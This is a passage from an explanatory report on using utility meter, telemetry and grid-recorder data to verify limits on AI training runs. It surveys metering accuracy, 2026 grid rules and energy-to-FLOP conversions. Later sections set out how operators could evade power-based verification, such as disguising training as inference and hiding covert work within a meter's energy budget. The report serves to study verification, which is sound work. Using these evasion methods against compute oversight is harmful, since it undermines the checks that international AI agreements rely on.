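# Utility and grid operator records as evidence of how much power a data center used

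## Why an inspector would want electricity records

A data center is a building full of computers, and its electricity usually comes from a utility, the company that delivers power to customers and bills them for it. The utility bases each bill on readings from a revenue meter, a certified instrument at the point where its network joins the customer's. A grid operator balances supply and demand across a whole region's transmission network, so it monitors large customers. Both organizations keep records for billing and engineering reasons unrelated to artificial intelligence (AI). But because AI computing uses a great deal of electricity, these records also indicate, indirectly, how heavily the computers were used.

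Electricity records interest people who design international agreements on AI because some proposed agreements would limit training runs, the long computations that produce AI models. Suppose a state has accepted such a limit, and an inspector (an outside party who checks whether declarations about computing are true) reaches a data center months after a suspected run ended. The chips are now being used for other work. The site still has a schedule of past jobs, activity logs and perhaps saved copies of models, but the data center's operator controls all of these and could have deleted or rewritten them. The utility or grid operator, however, made its own measurements of the electricity the site used.

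### Power, energy and the way to the chip

Power is the rate of electricity use at a given moment, measured in megawatts (MW) for a large site. Energy is power added up over time, measured in megawatt-hours (MWh), so a site that draws 100 MW for ten hours uses 1,000 MWh. A monthly bill mostly states energy use, which isn't enough to reconstruct how the load rose and fell. A series of power readings shows those changes, and an inspector can also use it to calculate the total energy.

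Electricity typically reaches a very large site over transmission lines at a hundred thousand volts or more. Transformers in a substation lower the voltage to tens of thousands of volts, and transformers near the computer halls lower it to a few hundred. Power supplies in the racks then convert alternating current to direct current, and regulators beside each chip deliver it at around one volt. Every step loses some energy as heat. The chips also turn practically all the electricity they receive into heat, and the cooling plant needs electricity to remove that heat.

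The revenue meter sits where power enters the site, so it measures the energy used by the AI chips, conversion losses, pumps and fans, lights, and any ordinary servers in the same building. Engineers express the overhead as power usage effectiveness, the energy entering the site divided by the energy reaching the computing equipment. At a value of 1.2, the site takes in 1.2 MWh for every 1 MWh that reaches the computers.

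A data center's electricity meter can record more than twice the power its AI chips use. Papers on verification often express computing capacity in H100s, an Nvidia chip introduced in 2022. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) gives the draw of one H100 as 700 watts, so 100,000 of them would draw 70 MW. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) puts the figure for 100,000 H100s at about 130 MW, because it starts from the datasheet of a complete server, which also contains ordinary processors, memory, network cards and fans. With an overhead factor of 1.2 for the building, the utility's meter would show about 156 MW, or roughly 112,000 MWh over thirty days. To work out the chips' share of a meter reading, an inspector has to account for both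 the overhead and the other server components, which requires a fairly good inventory of the building.

### Training and inference

An AI model consists largely of billions of numbers called weights. During training, thousands of chips each process a share of the data, calculate how the weights should change, exchange results over a fast network, update the weights and start again. A large run repeats this cycle about once a second for weeks or months, at a rate called its iteration cadence. Because the chips wait for one another, their power use tends to rise and fall together.

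Inference means running a finished model to answer requests. Each request uses a small share of the chips for a short time, and the load follows users' activity, which falls at night and on weekends. Training and inference use much the same arithmetic, mostly multiplying large tables of numbers. Researchers measure the size of a training run by its total number of floating-point operations, or FLOP.

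The distinction between training and inference matters because an agreement may forbid one and allow the other on the same chips. Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants to halt the development of superintelligent AI, have drafted an agreement that would do this. It bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and requires approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, but allows inference on existing models to continue. By their figures, 1,000 H100s would need about twelve days to reach the upper limit. A site with 100,000 would need less than three hours, so it could fit a forbidden run into an afternoon of otherwise permitted work.

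### Three things to find out

An inspector might want to know whether a data center was running, how much computation it did, and whether that computation was training. These questions need separate treatment because a record good enough for one may be useless for another.

Electricity records most easily show whether a site was running. A busy chip draws hundreds of watts more than one that is switched off, and across ten thousand chips the difference is far too large to be mistaken for lights and pumps. The draft by Scher and colleagues requires operators to power off any chips whose use inspectors cannot verify, and provides for continual checks that the chips stay off. Scher and Thiergart suggest confirming a shutdown from the site's power draw, combined with knowledge of any generators on the premises. Inspectors need to know about generators because a utility's meter may not register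 electricity that the site makes for itself. A complete record close to zero rules out a large training run, but a high reading shows only that something in the building was using power.

To estimate how much computation a data center did, an inspector subtracts the overhead from the electricity it used and divides the rest by the energy a chip spends on one arithmetic operation. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, expect this to give a reasonable approximation of the FLOP a facility completed. They add that coarse measurements may catch only large violations and that the conversion needs more research. Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, are more confident and write that aggregated power data can support an accurate estimate. The two groups probably differ partly because Harack and colleagues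 are discussing sensors on chips and racks, where there is little overhead, while Wasil and colleagues are discussing the total energy that reaches a data center from outside. Utility records measure that total, so the more cautious view applies to an inspector who relies on them.

It is much harder to tell whether the computation was training, because a month of training and a month of heavy inference can have the same energy total. The inspector would need to know how the load varied over time, in enough detail to see the pattern of the work, and even that may not be enough. Harack and colleagues judged in 2025 that fine-grained power data from equipment inside a data center could not yet reliably identify the workload, even when the operator was hiding nothing. That judgement may be out of date, since they cite a March 2024 study for the state of the art.

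Power records are harder to interpret when the operator is hiding something. Scher and Thiergart consider many ways of telling training from inference by power draw and similar measurements easy to fool. For instance, a state might accept training that runs 20% slower if the slower run looked like inference, and a government spending billions on AI could easily absorb the slowdown. They propose that an inspector read the code while measuring the power, confirm that the chips are doing permitted work, and later check that the power draw still matches this baseline. This works for future runs, but a run that finished before the first inspection has no baseline, so the inspector would have to reconstruct one from whatever code the operator chose to hand over.

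### Whose meter the proposals have in mind

Nearly every detailed proposal for verifying an AI agreement mentions power, but the word covers quite different practices. Some passages describe using grid data to find undeclared data centers, while others describe inspectors bringing their own instruments to a declared site, meaning one whose existence and use the state has already reported.

Wasil and colleagues focus mainly on the grid. They class energy monitoring among "national technical means", the arms-control term for methods a state can use without the consent of the state it suspects. Their passive version relies on grid data obtained by espionage, meaning utility and grid operator records that are stolen instead of requested. Their active version relies on devices that measure grid activity. As a precedent, they point to economists who compared China's reported growth with its energy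 consumption and suspected that the growth figures were too high. This is fairly close to the inspector's task because it checks a past claim against past electricity data, although the comparison is much coarser for a national economy than for a single building.

Scher and Thiergart list "power grid analysis" among the tasks of intelligence agencies, including analysis of off-grid generation. In the draft agreement, Scher and colleagues would look for unusually high power consumption and then send someone to the site, visiting every aluminum smelter if necessary to make sure none has become a secret data center. They rate power monitoring as very useful for international verification of clusters of 10,000 or 100,000 H100-equivalents and give it no rating at 1,000 or fewer. Harack and colleagues would compare data on electrical infrastructure with a state's list of declared sites to find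 omissions, but they say that power signatures at this scale reveal very little about the computation.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes six largely independent layers of verification, one of which consists of analog sensors, such as power meters, inside the AI data center. The operator declares what its chips did. Physically secured computers check the declarations, for example by re-running parts of the declared work, and the sensors are used to estimate the total amount of computation. If the declared work falls short of the total, the operator has left something out. The power data indicate only how much computation took place, while re-running the work establishes whether a job was training. Baker and colleagues say that suitable sensors still need to be designed and manufactured, and that better models are needed of how much power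 a given workload should draw.

Article VII of the draft agreement provides for continuous on-site verification and lists power measurements as one possible method, along with cameras, human inspectors and mechanisms built into the chips. In their commentary, Scher and colleagues expect power draw, heat and network traffic observed from a site's perimeter to give only "some clues". Harack and colleagues would attach power sensors to chips and racks as a cross-check on other data, but they warn that someone who samples a chip's power a thousand times a second can, under some conditions, extract the data it is processing. Aggregated readings don't carry that risk, so a utility's record, which usually combines a whole site's power use over minutes, should be fairly safe to show to a foreign inspector. The aggregation also makes the record less informative.

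Scher and Thiergart propose "power accounting", which uses the type and number of a data center's chips to calculate how much power it should draw, then compares this with how much it does draw. An excess would suggest that the operator had not declared all its chips. They warn that the comparison becomes difficult where old and new chips, or AI and ordinary chips, share a building. A utility's meter could supply the actual figure, including for past months.

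That retrospective use gets little attention. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) sorts the measures in eight proposals into categories. Five of the eight include power monitoring as a way to find hidden capacity, and four include measurements taken outside the chips at monitored sites. None of the categories covers the stored utility records of a declared site. The overlap among proposals is also weaker evidence of consensus than it looks, because few people work in the field. Aaron Scher, for example, is an author of three of the five proposals described above.

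This neglect of utility records is understandable because most of the proposals assume a regime that is already working, where an inspector's own meter is better in nearly every respect. It sits closer to the chips, it can record as finely as the parties allow, and the inspectors can seal it. But it can't record power used before it was installed. Scher and Thiergart estimate that sensors for chip activity would take one to three years to be ready, and note that equipping the world's stock of AI chips, which they put in the low millions, would require mass production. The draft agreement gives states 120 days to gather their chips into declared facilities. For a run that took place before the agreement, or after it but before inspectors installed their meters, the utility's meter may be the only instrument outside the operator's control that recorded the power used.

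The proposals disagree about how readily a state would share such data. Scher and colleagues regard electricity data as less sensitive than other intelligence, and so easier to share. Harack and colleagues argue that information about a power grid's structure is strategically valuable, and that a careless exchange could show a rival where all the major loads are. These arguments concern different kinds of data. A map of the grid is useful to an attacker, while the consumption history of one data center that the state has already declared reveals much less.

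### Independent of whom?

Utility records are third-party evidence only if someone other than the data center operator owns the meter, takes the readings and stores them. The utility loses revenue if it records too little, and the customer will complain if its bill is too high, so each has a reason to check the other. To alter its consumption records, the data center operator would need the utility's cooperation or access to the utility's systems. That is a serious obstacle for a company that has broken the rules without its government's knowledge.

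The utility's independence is a smaller obstacle for a government than for the company that runs the data center. Scher and Thiergart ask readers to imagine the most capable states as the violators, with potentially billions of dollars to spend on defeating verification, and Baker and colleagues also want methods that hold up against states determined to conceal what they do. Many states own their utilities, and others license and regulate them, so a record can be entirely independent of the company and still be open to interference by the government that signed the agreement. When the suspect is the state itself, the inspector has to establish separately that the record is independent of the government.

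## What is recorded, by whom and how often

A large data center normally takes its power through a dedicated substation, where nearly all the instruments an inspector might use are located. These instruments differ most in how often they record data. A revenue meter may store four values an hour, while a disturbance recorder, which saves detailed waveforms around a grid fault, takes about a thousand readings a second. The slow instruments are usually more accurate, and every large customer has them. The fast ones are installed to help run the grid, so a particular data center may not have any.

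### How a meter measures 100 megawatts

A 100 MW site fed at 138,000 volts, a common transmission voltage in the United States, draws about 420 amperes through each of three conductors. A meter can take only a few amperes at roughly 120 volts, so the utility first scales down both the current and the voltage. A current transformer is an iron ring around the conductor, wound with many turns of thin wire. The alternating current in the conductor magnetizes the ring, which induces a current in the wire equal to the conductor's current divided by the number of turns. With 120 turns, 420 amperes become 3.5. A voltage transformer reduces the voltage, in this example by a factor of 700.

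The meter multiplies the small current by the small voltage many times in each cycle and adds up the three phases to get about 1.2 kilowatts. Multiplying that by 84,000 (120 times 700) gives the site's 100 MW. The multiplier is a setting in the meter or the billing system, and a wrong value makes every reading wrong by the same factor, so an inspector would also want the installation and test documents.

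An accuracy class is the largest error a standard allows under stated conditions, as a percentage. A class 0.2 meter on a 100 MW load may be off by up to 0.2 MW. The current and voltage transformers add their own errors. In North America, a class 0.3 current transformer may be off by up to 0.3% at its full rated current and 0.6% at a tenth of it, and voltage transformers are commonly class 0.3 too. If all three errors are in the same direction, the reading could be off by 0.8 MW. If they are independent, a total error of a little under 0.5 MW is more likely.

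These errors are small. Using Scher and Thiergart's server figures and an overhead factor of 1.2, each H100 accounts for about 1.56 kW at the utility's meter. A 100 MW site would then hold about 64,000 H100s, and an error of 0.8 MW would equal the power used by about 500 of them. Over thirty days the site would use 72,000 MWh, with an error of at worst 576 MWh either way. If an inspector doesn't know the overhead factor to within a few percent, that adds much more uncertainty than the meter does.

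Much of the metering error is also constant. A current transformer that reads slightly low in March will read low by about the same amount in April, so comparisons between months at one meter are more accurate than the accuracy class suggests. At low load the percentage error grows, but the error in megawatts usually shrinks. A 0.6% error at 10 MW is 60 kW. The ordinary accuracy class sets no error limit below a tenth of the rated current, but utilities that expect such loads can install transformers with a wider range. Even a 5% error would hardly matter when checking that a 100 MW site had dropped to 2 MW.

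### Interval data and the rules that govern it

The meter stores a running total and the energy used in each fixed period. A reading of 25 MWh for 15 minutes means the site averaged 100 MW. The stored value would be the same whether the site drew a steady 100 MW or swung between 50 and 150 MW every second. Electricity markets need data for each period because the price changes from one period to the next, and each buyer has to pay for what its customers used in each period. The market's settlement period therefore largely determines the length of the periods a large customer's meter records.

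ERCOT, which operates most of the Texas grid, settles in 15-minute periods, and the local wires company owns and reads the meters. PJM, whose territory runs from New Jersey to Illinois and includes the data centers of northern Virginia, settles its real-time market every five minutes but accepts hourly totals for customers' load. The utility serving a Virginia site may therefore have finer meter data than PJM, so an inspector should ask the utility first.

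In the European Union, a 2017 regulation on electricity balancing sets a 15-minute settlement period. EU law on meter accuracy covers homes, shops and light industry, and national rules cover the meters on transmission connections. Great Britain uses half-hour settlement periods. Its metering code allows a total error of 0.5% at connections above 100 megavolt-amperes and requires a second meter there to check the first. A 100 MW data center would normally just exceed that threshold. The electricity supplier appoints the firm that maintains the equipment, so the British meter has a different chain of custody from the American one.

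China's provincial spot markets generally use 15-minute periods. The national industry standard calls for class 0.2 meters at settlement points of 220,000 volts and above. State-owned grid companies own and read these meters.

### Telemetry, phasors and waveforms

A grid operator can't wait for meter readings, so it relies on telemetry, which is readings sent from substations to the control room every few seconds. A device in the substation reports power, voltage and circuit breaker positions to the utility, which forwards them to the grid operator. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes the binding reliability rules for the United States and much of Canada, requires operators to collect the data they use for balancing at least once every six seconds.

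That rule mainly concerns power flowing across the borders of a region. Whether a data center has its own telemetry depends on its connection agreement and the grid operator's requirements. In the EU, a 2016 code on demand connections requires facilities newly connected to the transmission network to exchange time-stamped information with the grid operator, but lets each operator set the technical standard. Archiving software often drops a reading that barely differs from the last one, so the stored series can be coarser than the data that reached the control room.

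A phasor measurement unit (PMU) reports the size and phase angle of the voltage and current waves, with a time stamp from a satellite clock. Power can be calculated from these measurements. PMUs usually report 30 to 60 times per second, according to GE Vernova, a manufacturer. A draft rule by ERCOT (2014) called for at least 30 reports per second, clocks accurate to within a microsecond, and transmission of the data to a central computer. A PMU measures a data center's power only if it is connected to the line feeding that data center. Grid companies first put PMUs at power plants and major junctions, where a data center's activity appears only as a slight disturbance in the voltage, if at all.

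The disturbance recorder digitizes the waves all the time but keeps them only when something triggers it. NERC's *PRC-002-3*, an earlier version of the American recording standard, requires at least 16 samples per cycle, or 960 a second on a 60 Hz grid. The recorder must trigger on low voltage or excess current on one phase, and on the residual current that appears when the three phases no longer balance. It also saves at least two cycles from before the trigger. NERC calls this "fault recording" but reserves "dynamic disturbance recording" for a continuous series of voltage, current and power, which a PMU can supply.

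A training run that proceeds normally on a healthy grid won't trigger a disturbance recorder. The recorder only saves snapshots from moments when a line failed nearby, so it can't supply a history of the load. But the data center's operator doesn't choose when those failures happen, so an inspector could use a handful of snapshots from one month as random checks on a declaration that the site was idle.

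Utilities chose the recorders' locations to capture faults. NERC's *Technical Rationale for Reliability Standard PRC-002-5* (2023) describes a uniform method for picking the key junctions whose data engineers need to reconstruct an event, and a data center's connection may not be among them. Recorders also often share current transformers with the protection equipment. These transformers must handle the very large currents of a short circuit, so the American standard allows them an error of up to 3% at normal load. For a 100 MW site that is 3 MW, several times the error of the revenue meter, although the recorder still follows quick changes well.

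| Instrument | Usual owner | Recording interval | When it stores data | Likely error at 100 MW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue meter, running total | Utility | Read daily or monthly | Always | Under 1 MW |
| Revenue meter, interval data | Utility | 5 to 60 minutes, most often 15 or 30 | Always | Under 1 MW |
| Control-room telemetry | Utility, grid operator | 2 to 10 seconds | Continuously, often without small changes | 1 to 2 MW |
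| PMU | Transmission company | 1/60 to 1/30 of a second | Continuously | Up to about 3 MW on protection transformers |
| Disturbance recorder | Transmission company, sometimes the customer | About 1/1000 of a second | For a short time around a fault | Up to about 3 MW on protection transformers |

### What the instruments captured in Virginia

Three sudden losses of data center load in Virginia show what these instruments can record. PJM Inside Lines' *PJM, Dominion Review Large Load Transfer Event* reports that about 1,500 MW disappeared from the grid on July 10, 2024 and a similar amount on February 17, 2025. In the July 2024 event, 60 data centers switched to their own generators after voltage fluctuations, according to Maksimov's *Information Is Power*. Grid voltage rose to 7% above normal, and operators had to disconnect equipment that supports it. NERC's review found that the data centers'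 own protection systems had disconnected them, not utility equipment, according to Data Center Frontier's *Why NERC Now Sees AI Data Centers as Grid Actors*.

The loss of July 22, 2026 was more than twice as large. *July 22, 2026 Dominion Load Transfer Event* (Wharton, 2026) presents much of what PJM and the local utility, Dominion, measured. At 7:56 in the morning, a conductor pulled out of its sleeve on a 230,000-volt line. Dominion's protection analysis put the fault current at 28,800 amperes and found that the breakers had cleared each fault within two to three cycles, about a twentieth of a second at most. The measurements were fast enough for Dominion to tell that a single data center had fed current back into the fault, in three attempts.

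Slower instruments recorded the loss of load itself. PJM's plots, with time stamps at multiples of five seconds, show the whole region's load falling from 99,984 MW at 7:55:40 to 96,205 MW at 7:56:45. Grid frequency rose to 60.092 Hz because generators were suddenly producing more than customers used. Dominion's figures show the load in its own zone falling from 17,448 MW at 7:56 to 13,579 MW a minute later. Its timeline splits the loss into a first drop of 2,970 MW and a second of 1,099 MW, which came after the first had pushed up the voltage.

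The three sets of figures do not quite agree. PJM's curve shows a loss of 3,779 MW, Dominion's zone total shows 3,869 MW, and the two drops add up to 4,069 MW. Some difference is natural, since PJM's total includes millions of other customers whose use was changing at the same time. The timing is harder to explain. Dominion puts the second drop at 7:57:40, but PJM's curve had already fallen by the full 3,779 MW almost a minute earlier. This may be because control rooms often timestamp a reading when it arrives, not when the instrument took it. Dominion also marked its findings as preliminary. An inspector who compares two holders' telemetry should expect such discrepancies even when neither has falsified its records, and shouldn't treat a gap of some seconds as a sign of tampering.

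Customers brought their load back within 30 minutes. The episode would appear as two or three low readings in 15-minute interval data and as a shallow dip in hourly data. Neither would show that the loss came in two waves. The data centers had moved to backup power, so the fall in grid power did not mean that the computers had stopped.

The published figures do not cover individual sites. Dominion gives the peak load of each cluster of data centers, 4,247.6 MW for Loudoun County and 2,186.2 MW for Prince William County, but no record of any single customer's load over time. The utility must have most of those records, since it bills from them.

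### What 2026 changed for data centers

The losses in Virginia prompted new rules, several of which would put recorders on data centers that now have none. Most of these rules were still proposals in early December 2026.

NERC acted first, issuing a Level 3 alert, its highest grade, on May 4. In the sixth of the alert's seven actions, NERC asks transmission companies to install recorders that capture how data centers behave during disturbances, or to get access to recorders the data centers already have. The recorders should run continuously at low resolution and switch to high resolution when a fault triggers them. NERC's *Essential Action to Industry* (2026) leaves the sampling rate, the triggers and how long the data is kept to be settled for each facility. Companies had to acknowledge the alert and report on their progress by August 3, but the alert doesn't require them to carry out the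 actions.

The alert's first action may be more useful to an inspector than the recorders. In it, NERC asks grid planners to collect a description of each site, including the share of its load that goes to computing equipment, the fastest rate at which the load can rise or fall, and what the site is for. NERC lists AI training, inference and cryptocurrency mining as separate uses and suggests giving percentages for sites with several. Maksimov puts computing equipment at 60 to 95% of a data center's demand, so a site-specific figure would make estimates of computing load from the utility's meter readings much less uncertain. The utility would also hold an earlier statement of the site's purpose, which the customer made with its grid connection in mind rather than an arms-control inspection. These are still the customer's own claims, and the planner has no particular means of checking them.

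On July 16 the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), the US regulator that approves NERC's standards, ordered NERC to submit enforceable rules for computational loads by the end of the year and asked for a plan for further standards by March 2027 (FERC, 2026). *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption* (Walton, 2026) reported that NERC's drafts passed their final industry ballot in October. NERC submitted its proposal to FERC in November, according to *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements* (Patel, 2026). The standards become enforceable only once FERC approves them.

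*NERC Computational Load Update* (Meier, 2026) summarizes the drafts as they stood in August. CLO-001 would make the site description mandatory. The description would have to include the percentage of computing equipment and its expected use, and be updated at least every 13 months. CLO-002 would require data centers to supply whatever operating data the grid operator specifies for real-time monitoring. That would give telemetry a firm legal basis, but the summary gives no fixed reporting rate, and the grid operator would decide how often the readings arrive.

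The draft CLO-003 requires fault recording and continuous disturbance recording on all three phases, either at the high-voltage side of the site's main transformer or at the point where the site joins the grid. Either location is close to ideal for an outside observer, because everything the site draws from the grid passes through it. The draft also requires the data center to log every operation of its own circuit breakers, including those on its generators.

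Meier reports that the owner of the main transformer is responsible for the recorders, and at many large sites that could be the data center company. The owner would also synchronize the clock and hand over the data on request. A grid engineer investigating a fault has little reason to distrust this arrangement, but an inspector looking for a hidden training run would be relying on a recorder owned by the company under inspection, and would need the utility's revenue meter to check its data.

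The size threshold also reflects the needs of the grid. In May NERC was considering registration for sites of 20 MW or more, connected at 60,000 volts. By August it had raised the figures to 50 MW and 100,000 volts. A 49 MW site could hold about 31,000 H100s at 1.56 kilowatts each. By Scher and colleagues' figures, it could reach the upper limit of their draft agreement in roughly nine hours. The site would still have a revenue meter, but none of the new recording duties would apply.

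The regional grid operators' proposals are mostly about keeping data centers connected during faults, known as ride-through. On November 16, PJM asked FERC to approve ride-through requirements for computational loads of 50 MW or more. The requirements would start on January 16, 2027, and existing sites would have a year to comply. The summary in PJM Inside Lines' *PJM Proposes New Rules to Protect Grid Reliability* (2026) doesn't list any duty to record data or provide telemetry. But new sites would have to demonstrate compliance, and PJM could hardly judge how they behaved in a real fault without measurements.

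MISO, which runs the grid across much of the central United States, proposed to define large loads as those above 50 MW and computational loads as the subset with at least 25 MW of computing equipment. Howland (2026) explains in *Large loads face reliability requirements under MISO proposal* that the separate class lets MISO set specific requirements for data centers. To apply the definition, MISO would need to know how much computing equipment a site contains. ERCOT, the Texas grid operator, has already adopted its ride-through rule for large computational loads, according to Texas RE's *Large Load Risk*. That rule also concerns how a site behaves during a fault and doesn't in itself require a running record of the site's load.

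Even if FERC approves NERC's standards quickly, installing the recorders will take years. The draft timetable in *Project 2026-02 Outreach* (Wharton, 2026) gave owners of existing sites three years to equip half of those sites and until January 1, 2032 to finish. If a run ends before its site gets a recorder, an inspector would have the revenue meter's interval data and any telemetry or PMU data the utility collected.

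## How much computation an energy total can prove or rule out

The number of operations a data center performs per unit of energy depends on the chip, the software and the building, and also on choices an operator can make to mislead. An example with an honest operator shows how large the uncertainty is without deception.

### From 10²⁶ FLOP to gigawatt-hours

*What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026) puts recent frontier training runs at roughly 10²⁶ FLOP. If a run of that size uses H100s that each complete 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, counting only the arithmetic that the training method requires, it takes 2.5 × 10¹¹ chip-seconds, or about 69 million chip-hours. If each chip adds 1.3 kW to the utility's meter reading, the total is about 90 gigawatt-hours (GWh), or 90,000 MWh. Finishing in 90 days would take about 32,000 chips and a steady 42 MW.

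The assumed speed is about 40% of the chip's theoretical peak. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) lists that peak as 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, and it is half that for the 16-bit formats common in training. Real runs fall short of the peak because chips sometimes sit idle until data arrives or other chips finish their work. *H100 vs GB200 NVL72 Training Benchmarks* (Patel and Nishball, 2025) reports that Meta reached 41% when it trained Llama 3 405B, a model with 405 billion weights, on 16,000 H100s. Benchmark runs on up to 2,304 chips reached about 54%, so 40% is realistic for a very large run and slightly low for a well-tuned one.

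The figure of 1.3 kW per H100 is also reasonable. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing, puts server power at 1,275 watts per H100 and adds 14% for equipment outside the servers, such as network switches. A building overhead factor of 1.2 brings this to 1.74 kW at full load. But chips in training don't always run at full load, and Epoch AI puts their average draw at about three-quarters of peak, which gives 1.31 kW. Scher and Thiergart's server figures led to 1.56 kW because they are for servers running at their rated maximum.

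The building overhead is the least certain factor. In a breakdown of power use at peak operation, Epoch AI uses 1.4 instead of 1.2, and the chips then account for only about 40% of the site's power. Using 1.4 in the example gives 106 GWh. Cooling accounts for much of the difference, and two sites with the same chips can cool them quite differently.

### Newer chips and smaller numbers

Dividing 1.3 kW by 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second gives 3.25 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) of energy at the utility's meter per useful operation. This figure has been falling as hardware efficiency improves, by roughly 40% a year according to Epoch AI's topic page *AI energy use*.

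The GB200, from Nvidia's Blackwell generation, has a 16-bit peak of 2,500 trillion operations per second, according to the chip research firm SemiAnalysis. Epoch AI puts its server power at 1,833 watts per chip. With the same 40% utilization and the same overheads as before, each chip completes 10¹⁵ useful operations per second and adds 1.88 kW to the metered load. On these chips, the 10²⁶ FLOP run takes 28 million chip-hours and 52 GWh. About 13,000 chips drawing 24 MW could finish it in 90 days. An inspector who wrongly believed the building held H100s would estimate 5.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP from those 52 GWh, a little over half the true figure.

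The energy a training run needs also depends on the number format and the software. In the benchmarks that Patel and Nishball analyze, training a model the size of GPT-3 on H100s took 3.63 joules per token (a word or piece of a word) with 16-bit numbers and 2.46 joules with 8-bit numbers. If the GB200 saved energy in the same proportion, the run would need only about 35 GWh. On the same 128 H100s, a year of updates to Nvidia's software raised 16-bit utilization from 34% to 54%.

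These factors will keep changing. *Vera Rubin NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72?* (Ibarra, Shan and Nishball, 2026) reports that Nvidia's next generation, Rubin, doubles Blackwell's throughput on 8-bit and 4-bit numbers. In July 2026 engineers were still bringing the first Rubin systems into service. An inspector therefore can't use one conversion factor for every site. The inspector needs to know the chip model, the number format and preferably the software version in use during the period the energy record covers.

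### Comparison with real runs

Two published estimates cover frontier models trained on H100s. Patel and Nishball estimate that Llama 3 405B took 8.8 joules per token to train, counting all the power the site draws from the utility, or about 37 GWh over 15 trillion tokens. Training takes about six operations per weight per token, so the run was about 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. For Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, Epoch AI estimates 246 million H100-hours and 310 GWh. Epoch AI also estimates that the run used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP and lists it as the largest known as of July 2026.

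| Run | Size (FLOP) | Energy (GWh) | GWh per 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example, H100 | 10²⁶ | 90 | 90 |
| Worked example, GB200, 16-bit | 10²⁶ | 52 | 52 |
| Llama 3 405B, H100 | 3.6 × 10²⁵ | 37 | 101 |
| Grok 4, H100 | 5 × 10²⁶ | 310 | 62 |

Both published figures are estimates, not meter readings. Patel and Nishball combine an estimate of a cluster's power with the 54% utilization from the benchmarks. At the same power and the 41% utilization Meta achieved, the estimate would be about 48 GWh. The Grok 4 figures imply that each chip averaged 5.6 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, or 57% of the 16-bit peak, which is high for a run of that size. xAI may have used 8-bit numbers for part of the work, or the inputs may be wrong. Epoch AI warns that its Grok 4 figures rest largely on xAI's public statements, which are often vague. It also notes that mobile gas turbines appear to have supplied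 most of the site's power during the run, so a utility's meter might have missed much of the 310 GWh.

Even so, the estimates are fairly close. An inspector who found 90 GWh at a site full of H100s, and used the two real runs as the range, would conclude that the site had done between 0.9 × 10²⁶ and 1.5 × 10²⁶ operations. That range is narrow enough to tell a 10²⁶ FLOP site from a 10²⁵ FLOP site, but not to enforce a limit with a margin of a few percent.

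The result is also a total for everything the chips did, while agreements usually limit individual runs. Ostrovsky reports that final training runs used less than a quarter of research and development computing at three AI companies, and that experiments and abandoned models used much of the rest. The 90 GWh could have powered one large run or a thousand small ones. The total is an upper limit on any single run at that site. If a run was spread over several sites, the inspector has to add up the records from all of them to find the limit.

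### An operator who hides work

So far we have assumed that the operator is honest about the chips and how they were used. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) ask how much computation a dishonest operator could hide from a power meter. In their scenario, the operator performs all the operations it declares but also runs extra work in secret. Nobody can forge the inspector's meter readings, but the operator controls everything else, including the data, the clock speed and what the chip does when idle.

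They start from the physics of a chip. Each time a transistor circuit switches, it charges or discharges a small capacitance, and the power this takes is αCV²f. Here C is the total capacitance of the circuits, α the fraction of it that switches in each clock cycle, V the supply voltage and f the clock frequency. If the chip completes N operations per cycle, it performs F = Nf operations per second. Replacing f with F/N gives the model:

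P = rF + P₀

P is the power draw, and r is the energy per operation, equal to αCV²/N. P₀ is the overhead power, which the chip draws whether or not it is computing. r does not depend directly on the clock frequency, because a faster clock increases the power and the number of operations together. A faster clock changes r only because it usually needs a higher voltage.

The inspector sees P but not r, F or P₀. A chip doing many low-energy operations can draw the same power as one doing fewer high-energy operations, so the inspector can't work out the number of operations from the power reading alone. Kimpson and colleagues measured how far r can vary on an Nvidia A100, the H100's predecessor. They multiplied large matrices in 60 combinations of number format, memory use and data. The least energy per operation was 0.786 picojoules, for 8-bit integers that were all zero. The most was 19.5 picojoules,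 for 32-bit numbers chosen so that every bit flipped from one number to the next. The format accounted for a factor of 13.5 and the data for a factor of 1.88, while fetching data from more distant memory added only 4%.

### The energy budget and the capacity limit

Over a period of length T the meter registers a total energy E, which has three parts:

E = r_dec × C_dec + r_cov × C_cov + E₀

C_dec and C_cov are the numbers of declared and covert operations, r_dec and r_cov are their average energies per operation, and E₀ is the overhead energy. The inspector knows C_dec, but knows only that r_dec is between r_low and r_high and that E₀ is within a range of width ΔE₀. An honest operator could have had high overhead and data that took a lot of energy to process, so the inspector can't object unless the energy total E exceeds r_high × C_dec plus the highest possible overhead.

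A dishonest operator does the opposite. It runs the declared work on cheap data, keeps the overhead low and spends the energy it saves on hidden operations, in the cheapest form the chip offers. The most it can afford is:

C_cov = [(r_high − r_low) × C_dec + ΔE₀] / r_cov

To compare chips of different sizes, Kimpson and colleagues divide by C_max, the number of operations the chip could complete in the period if it ran the declared format at full speed throughout. They write h for C_dec/C_max, the declared utilization. The hidden work that the energy budget allows, as a share of C_max, is then sh + b, where:

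- s = (r_high − r_low)/r_cov is the number of hidden operations that each declared operation can pay for
- b = ΔE₀/(r_cov × C_max) is the hidden work that the uncertainty in the overhead can pay for.

The hidden work also has to fit on the chip. The declared work takes up at least a share h of the period, which leaves 1 − h. If the covert format runs γ times as fast as the declared one, the free time has room for (1 − h)γ. Both limits apply, so the bound is the smaller one:

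β(h) = min[sh + b, (1 − h)γ]

Declaring more work (a higher h) raises the energy limit because it gives more cover, but lowers the capacity limit because it leaves less time. The operator does best where the two limits are equal, at h = (γ − b)/(s + γ).

### What the A100 measurements gave

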